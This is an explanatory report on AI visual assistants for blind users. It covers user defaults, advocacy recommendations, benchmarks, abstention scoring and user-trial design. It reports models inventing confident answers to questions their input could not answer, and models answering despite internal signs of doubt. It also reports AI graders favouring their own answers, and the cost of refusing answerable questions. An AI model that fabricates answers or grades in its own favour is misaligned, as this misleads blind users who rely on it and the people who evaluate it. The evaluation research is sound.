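**Defaults or settings.** No single default suits everyone. One man who had lost his sight as an adult wanted exact shades of blue, while a woman blind from birth wanted only broad colours. Settings could serve both, but many people won't find them. Even in *Say It My Way*, where researchers taught the techniques in person, participants used some of them very little at home. A participant in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey asked for tutorial videos because "I'm sure there are features I'm not aware of."

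People also steered the app slightly less often when they were in a hurry (46% of conversations, compared with 54%), even though a shorter answer would have helped most then. A good default therefore matters more than a long settings menu. An app could ask one or two questions when someone first opens it, remember the answers and let the user change them by saying so. It could also accept a question along with the first photo, which would remove much of the unwanted description without any settings.

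### What the American Foundation for the Blind recommends

The American Foundation for the Blind's two 2026 reports recommend many of the same things. Hanuschock and Silverman want companies to let people choose how detailed descriptions are, add sounds or vibrations that help with taking photos, and have chatbots explain within the conversation what happens to people's data. In March, the foundation had asked for easier access to the sources behind an answer and for tools that let developers check whether a system treats disabled people fairly.

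These recommendations are based on a survey rather than trials of the features, and the evidence for some is mixed. Many people already found Seeing AI's beeps unhelpful, so the quality of an app's sounds matters as well as the number. The foundation also wants companies to set realistic expectations, especially about medical information and safe travel. This is worthwhile, but people can't tell from a general warning which answer is wrong.

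### Blind people as designers

Hanuschock and Silverman also recommend employing disabled people as designers and developers as well as testers. Testers usually join after the main decisions have been made, when a blind tester of Be My AI could report, for example, that the opening description was too long. A blind designer could have asked earlier why the photo had to come before the question.

Kim's clay test grew out of his own experience of editing 3D models with the help of spoken descriptions and finding existing captions for such models inadequate. The test showed gaps in people's understanding that a check for false statements would have missed. ScribeMe, the description app that Rizk and colleagues reported on, also has a blind developer, Mark Morad, who designed it particularly for people with no sight.

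Designers can also learn what to build by asking users. Georgia Tech (2026) describes work with five blind and low-vision high school students and two of their teachers. The students already used EarSketch, a website that teaches programming through music, and the researchers asked them to imagine an AI assistant for it. They wanted help finding their way around the program and locating errors in their code, but they didn't want the assistant to write the song for them. As one said, "You won't learn anything." A company that measured only how quickly students finished might have built an assistant that wrote the song.

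None of this proves that products by blind designers work better, because nobody has compared them fairly with others. One designer also can't represent all blind people. Kim is an engineer, and someone who is new to AI or losing their sight late in life may want something different. The Georgia Tech researchers plan to build their assistant and try it in classrooms, which could show whether what five students asked for helps others learn.

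## Testing assistants for blind users

A developer who makes an app decline to answer more often, or give shorter answers, needs to know whether the change helped. Developers usually test this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers can put to any model. Benchmarks are quick to run and make models easy to compare, but most well-known image benchmarks poorly predict how a model will handle a blind person's photos.

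### What ordinary image tests leave out

Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, told Hildebrandt about the standard tests he and his colleagues had reviewed before building their own. Sighted people had usually taken the photos and shared them online. The photos were easy to make out, and the questions about them were short, easy to answer and often in English. A model can do very well on these tests and still fail on a photo of a blurred label with half the brand name missing.

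The questions are also artificial. Gurari and colleagues compared 14 earlier collections of questions about pictures and found that all the questions came from crowdworkers, research staff or software, rather than from people who needed the answers. Most of the collections' creators also assumed that every question had an answer, but a blind person can easily ask about something the camera missed.

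Tests can also reward guessing if they give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose ten medicine labels are unreadable, and each could plausibly say 100 mg or 200 mg. A model that guesses will score about five points, even though about five of its answers give the wrong dose. A model that says it can't read the labels will give no wrong doses but score zero.

### VizWiz as a test

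The VizWiz dataset of 2018 was the first large test to use blind people's own photos and questions. Gurari and colleagues kept 8,000 of the questions for testing. Ten crowdworkers answered each question, and a model's answer got full marks if it matched those of about three or more of them. In 29% of cases, at least half the crowdworkers said the question couldn't be answered, so a model could get full marks by answering "unanswerable".

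Three leading models trained on ordinary web photos scored about 14%. After training on VizWiz, the best reached 47.5%, compared with 75% for people. That score overstates how well the model could answer questions, because more than half of it came from declining to answer. The model scored 78% on unanswerable questions but only 22% on questions whose answer was a number.

VizWiz also lacks some of the most important photos. Before publishing it, Gurari and colleagues removed pictures that could identify someone, including prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail. Removing them was right for the people who took them, but it makes a good VizWiz score weak evidence that a model can read a letter from the bank.

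In a 2025 comparison of nine models, the two highest scores (75.6% and 72.2%) came from models whose training data included VizWiz questions. Those scores are about the same as people's scores in 2018, but they may be partly due to training on questions from the same collection used in the test.

### A test that began with a survey

That comparison was part of a larger project by Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. The researchers first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments about what they wanted from AI. They wrote the questions with the help of blind people and recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The main complaint was inaccurate answers that were hard to check. Participants also mentioned handwriting, braille, currency and poor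 support for their own language.

Only about five respondents called themselves legally blind, so the survey probably reflects the needs of people with low vision more than those of people with no sight.

The researchers then tested twelve models across five tasks: describing photos, answering questions about photos, reading braille, recognising objects in videos and answering questions about videos. (Hildebrandt's article gives the number of models as 13, but the paper lists twelve.) Blind and low-vision people took the photos and videos, and software generated the braille images. All the models were openly available, so the results don't apply directly to apps that run on OpenAI's or Google's best models. Seven to nine models took each part shown here.

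| Part of the test | Lowest score | Highest score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photos, in English | 40.2 | 75.6 | PaliGemma |
| The same kind of questions in other languages | 16.9 | 44.9 | Qwen2-VL |
| Copying out braille sentences | 2.0 | 73.8 | Qwen2-VL |
| Everyday objects in videos | 52.2 | 69.8 | Qwen2-VL |
| Assistive devices in videos | 20.8 | 44.2 | MiniCPM-V 2.6 |
| Video questions about colour, shape or number | 56.0 | 78.2 | LLaVA-Video |
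| Video questions about position | 46.3 | 64.1 | VideoChat-Flash |
| Video questions with no answer in the video | 7.7 | 17.7 | MiniCPM-V 2.6 |

(Scores run from 0 to 100. The braille score measures how closely the letters and words match the original, so it isn't a percentage of correct sentences.)

**Braille.** Seven of the eight models that tried to read braille scored below 10. The low scores seem to come from a gap in training rather than a limit on what the models can learn. The team trained one of the seven, Llama 3.2, on pictures of braille sentences, and its score rose from 8.5 to about 86. Most of the improvement came within the first 30,000 examples. The dots in these pictures were computer-drawn, with blur and other flaws added, and photos of embossed paper may be harder to read. Even after training, Llama answered only about half the questions about a braille paragraph exactly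 right.

Models were much worse at recognising the assistive devices blind people use than at recognising objects like TV remotes. One model mistook a liquid level indicator, which warns the user that a cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup. There were only 156 videos of assistive devices, so small differences between models mean little.

**Other languages.** The researchers used software to translate 500 questions and their answers into 34 languages. Asked in English for the title of a book, one model correctly answered "dog years", but when asked in Greek it replied that the question couldn't be answered. PaliGemma, the best model in English, fell from 75.6% to 16.9%, partly because it often answered in English. Translation errors explain some of the drop, but there were too few to explain all of it. When people checked translations in seven languages, about one in six had an error, often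 in a brand name.

**Unanswerable questions.** The most worrying results came from questions that the video couldn't answer. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model replied "Amazon", though the video didn't show the writing. The best model recognised fewer than one in five of these questions as unanswerable. The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when the video didn't contain the answer. Every model improved, but most still got no more than half of these questions right. The two that improved most also began declining questions they could have answered.

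### Videos from blind people's daily lives

*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tests models on longer and less tidy material than earlier tests did. It includes 530 videos, about 44 hours in all, that visually impaired people had posted on platforms such as YouTube and Bilibili. Few public videos showed someone being guided through a task, so sighted annotators studied the real videos and filmed 231 staged ones. The benchmark has 14,526 annotations.

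The test has three tasks. In the first, a model watches a walk and has to warn the user about things like steps and crossings without being asked. In the second, it answers questions about the surroundings, and in the third, it gives step-by-step guidance towards a goal. A warning earned marks only if it came within the right few seconds. GPT-5 then scored each response by comparing its wording with a reference answer.

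| Model | Overall | Warnings | Questions | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.8 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.1 | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.2 | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 19.1 | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 13.6 | 11.8 | 38.9 | 27.1 |

The overall scores are low mainly because warnings count for most of the total. The scoring also doesn't directly account for needless warnings. LiveCC, which comments on video as it plays, spoke during 76% of the moments that called for a warning because it described almost everything. It scored only 3.1 for warnings because its comments were poor. A model that talked just as constantly but made better comments could score well, even though it would make it harder for a blind pedestrian to hear the traffic.

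The paper gives an example of a misleading question, in which a person standing on a fixed staircase asked why the escalator wasn't moving and whether there was a power cut. Qwen2.5-VL replied that the escalator might be out of service, and InternVL3.5 suggested a malfunction. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro said the person was on a staircase. But GPT-5 also advised the person to move left or right until they felt an escalator handrail, and to step on if it was moving. The reference answer mentions only an escalator on the right, so this advice could have put the person on an escalator going the wrong way.

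In another example, a user asked how much time was left on a washing machine. InternVL3.5 replied that the control panel with the time was visible, which helps only someone who can see it. GPT-5 explained how to move the camera to make the display readable. Gemini said 25 minutes were left. Liu and colleagues count that as a suitable response, but their reference answer was to move the camera closer, so Gemini may have guessed. These single examples can't show how often each model fails to account for the user's blindness, but the open models scored far lower on guidance overall.

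### Can AI mark the answers?

In one test, GPT-5 was both the marker and the top-scoring model. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI markers are reliable for this kind of work. The researchers took good answers to questions about videos and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 add a fault to each, such as leaving out an obstacle or wrongly saying that a path was safe. They then asked seven models to identify the kind of fault from a list of twelve. GPT-5.4 did best, with 52.6% correct, even though it could name two kinds of fault and needed only one to be right. It was particularly weak at noticing that an answer had left something out, which is also the hardest kind of error for a blind user to catch.

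When choosing between its own answer and the reference answer, GPT-5.4 picked its own 94.2% of the time, whichever came first. Some of its answers may have been better, since reference answers aren't perfect. But Claude and four of the five open models also mostly chose their own answers. The marker in VIABench has the easier job of comparing a response with a reference, so GPT-5's lead there may be real. A second marker from another company would help settle whether it is.

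Marking can also miss an answer that is true but useless. If someone asks whether there is tactile paving nearby, "yes" is correct, but they need to know where it is. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, give separate scores for whether an answer is correct and, from 0 to 5, how well it serves a blind user. Their criteria come from earlier research on blind people's preferences:

- accurate directions
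- accurate distances
- safe advice that the user can act on
- no invented details
- enough information
- no unnecessary words

The criteria put correctness first, so a false answer can't outscore a true one by being better written. After training on answers rewritten to meet these criteria, three models became slightly more accurate and shortened their answers by up to half. AI models did most of the scoring and rewriting, but a team of four people checked the results against the videos.

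### Scoring an assistant that can decline

To reward a model for declining when it should, a test has to treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. The simplest way is to subtract something for each error:

score = right − λ × wrong

Here λ (lambda) is the number of right answers needed to offset one wrong answer. Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each. Model A answers them all and gets 78 right and 22 wrong. Model B gets 70 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer 25.

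| Penalty λ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 72.5 | 68.75 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 56 | 65 |
| 4 | −10 | 50 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, A scores higher. B has 8 fewer right answers but 17 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher when the penalty for each wrong answer, λ, is above about 0.47 (8/17). B is therefore the better choice if avoiding two wrong answers is worth giving up one right one.

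The penalty also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average, and declining earns nothing. Answering therefore scores higher than declining only when p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). This means the model should be more than 50% sure when λ is 1 and more than 90% sure when λ is 9.

No single λ suits every question. A wrong shirt colour might deserve a penalty of 0.5 and a wrong dose a penalty of 100. Declining also burdens the user, who then has to take another photo or find a person to help. If each refusal carries a penalty of 0.1, B loses 2.5 points and needs a λ above about 0.62 to win. A fair report would give separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply their own penalties. It would also separate false answers from vague ones, which the product-photo study counted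 together.

### Models that answer despite signs of doubt

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, use a different score that doesn't need a λ. Their test, published in August 2026, has 1,404 pairs of simulated videos of things like falling balls, dice and seesaws. In one video of each pair, the viewer can work out what happens. In the other, a wall hides the result, say, or the video stops too early. The score is

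accuracy × (share of unanswerable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined)

with negative results counted as zero. A model that never declines scores zero, and so does one that always declines.

Of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when the instructions didn't mention declining. It got 63% of the answerable questions right, declined 49% of the unanswerable ones and wrongly declined 1.5% of the answerable ones. That gives a score of 0.63 × (0.49 − 0.015), or about 0.30. The published score is 0.292 because the researchers averaged over four sets of videos. Models did much better when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was too thin. GPT-5 Pro declined 64% of the unanswerable questions, up from 18%, and the best score, from a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.568.

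The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the numbers that an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, computes while it processes a video and a question. Given one answerable and one unanswerable case, the classifier could tell which was which up to 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the model's internal calculations often contained a signal that the question couldn't be answered, even when the model answered it anyway. Strengthening that signal made the model decline to answer more often, and weakening it made the model decline less often.

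Models were also about four times as likely to decline when the question itself was faulty, such as one about a ball of a colour that wasn't there, as when the video lacked the evidence to answer. A blind person with a poor photo usually faces the second problem. But TRAPSBench didn't test blind users or their photos, and a video with a hidden seesaw is very different from a photo of a smudged label.

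### Training models to decline

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, September 2026) found the same gap with ordinary photographs. When eleven models were simply asked questions, the open ones declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the closed ones 16.3%. When the models were instead asked whether each question could be answered, the open ones caught 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed ones 94.9%. But in that test the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the answerable questions, which would be a serious nuisance in an app.

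He and Chen's training method, Rep2Act, makes a model commit itself before it writes anything else. The model first produces a letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable. One part of the training ties this letter to the model's internal signal, another makes the choice between the letters more decisive, and a third makes the answer that follows agree with the letter. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then made the right choice between answering and declining 86% of the time, up from 57%. (Half the test questions were unanswerable, so always answering would score 50%.)

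*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to get models to decline unanswerable questions without retraining. The method identifies patterns of internal activity that occur when a model rightly declines and others that occur when it rightly answers. As the model processes a question, the method strengthens the first set and weakens the second. This worked best when the question didn't fit the picture, and less well when the right answer was missing from a list of options.

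Both methods are promising, but the researchers tested them on small open models and existing image collections. Testing them on VizWiz photos with unreadable labels would be a useful next step, as long as the test also counted how often the model refused to read legible labels.

### What the scores omit

Benchmarks usually don't score response time, so a correct answer earns the same mark whether it is 10 words long or 160. VIABench timed some models separately, and InternVL3.5 took about 15.5 seconds to respond to 32 frames of video. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 20 metres in that time.

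They also leave out the user's effort. Each of Model B's 25 refusals could mean turning a tin round and trying again, and some people find it hard to hold a phone steady.

It also matters how many errors users catch. In Hong and Kacorri's test with grocery products, people caught about half of the app's mistakes. If that held for model A, 11 of its 22 errors would go unnoticed. Model B's 5 errors might be more convincing, and if people caught only one, 4 would go unnoticed. B would still be safer, but by a smaller margin than in the raw error counts. No benchmark can measure those catch rates, because they depend on people.

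Getting a soup wrong and getting a dose wrong can count as equal errors in a test, but a wrong dose can do far more harm. A test may also miss the worst errors because they are rare. If an app makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 answers, a test of 551 answers has a 58% chance of finding none.

### What a trial with users could measure

A trial could fill many of these gaps. For example, 40 blind and low-vision people, including beginners and people who have recently lost their sight, could use two assistants for two weeks each. Half would start with one assistant and half with the other, and nobody would know which was which. Because everyone would use both, differences in skill between people would affect the comparison less.

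The app would record how long each task took, from opening the camera to the last question, and how many photos it needed. After an answer, the user would tap one of three buttons to show whether they would act on it, check it or ignore it. Sighted checkers would later compare the answers with the photos. The researchers could then count the false answers people would have acted on and the true ones they would have spent time checking.

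Participants would also report any harm, such as a ruined dinner or a missed bill. For dangerous tasks, researchers could send everyone the same empty medicine boxes and ask what dose each one lists. The researchers would know the right answers, and nobody would take any medicine. The boxes could include rare cases, such as two nearly identical packages with different doses.

Such trials cost far more than running a benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 40 participants spent ten hours on the study and received $30 an hour. Paying them would cost $12,000. At two answers a day for four weeks, they would produce 2,240 answers. Two checkers spending three minutes each on every answer would need 224 hours in total, which would cost another $6,720 at the same rate. These figures leave out the researchers' salaries and the cost of building the app. Even with 2,240 answers, a mistake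 that happens once in 1,000 answers would have about a one in ten chance of never appearing.

Studies vary in how much money and work they require. Zhao and colleagues paid two blind or low-vision people $15 each to compare 20 pairs of answers over a voice call. This measured how clear and helpful the answers sounded, but not whether they were true. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues needed a federal grant for their two-week diary study, and a blindness organisation helped them recruit people and test early versions of the app. Four people judged every attempt in the trial of a computer-use agent.

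Results also go out of date quickly. The diary study's entries date from late 2024, and the paper came out in February 2026, when newer models were already in use. Researchers could save money by keeping the photos and questions, with participants' permission, and running them through each new model. They would have to repeat only the part that depends on people's reactions. But people may not want to share photos of their letters and prescriptions, so researchers would probably have to use staged photos for the cases where mistakes matter most.
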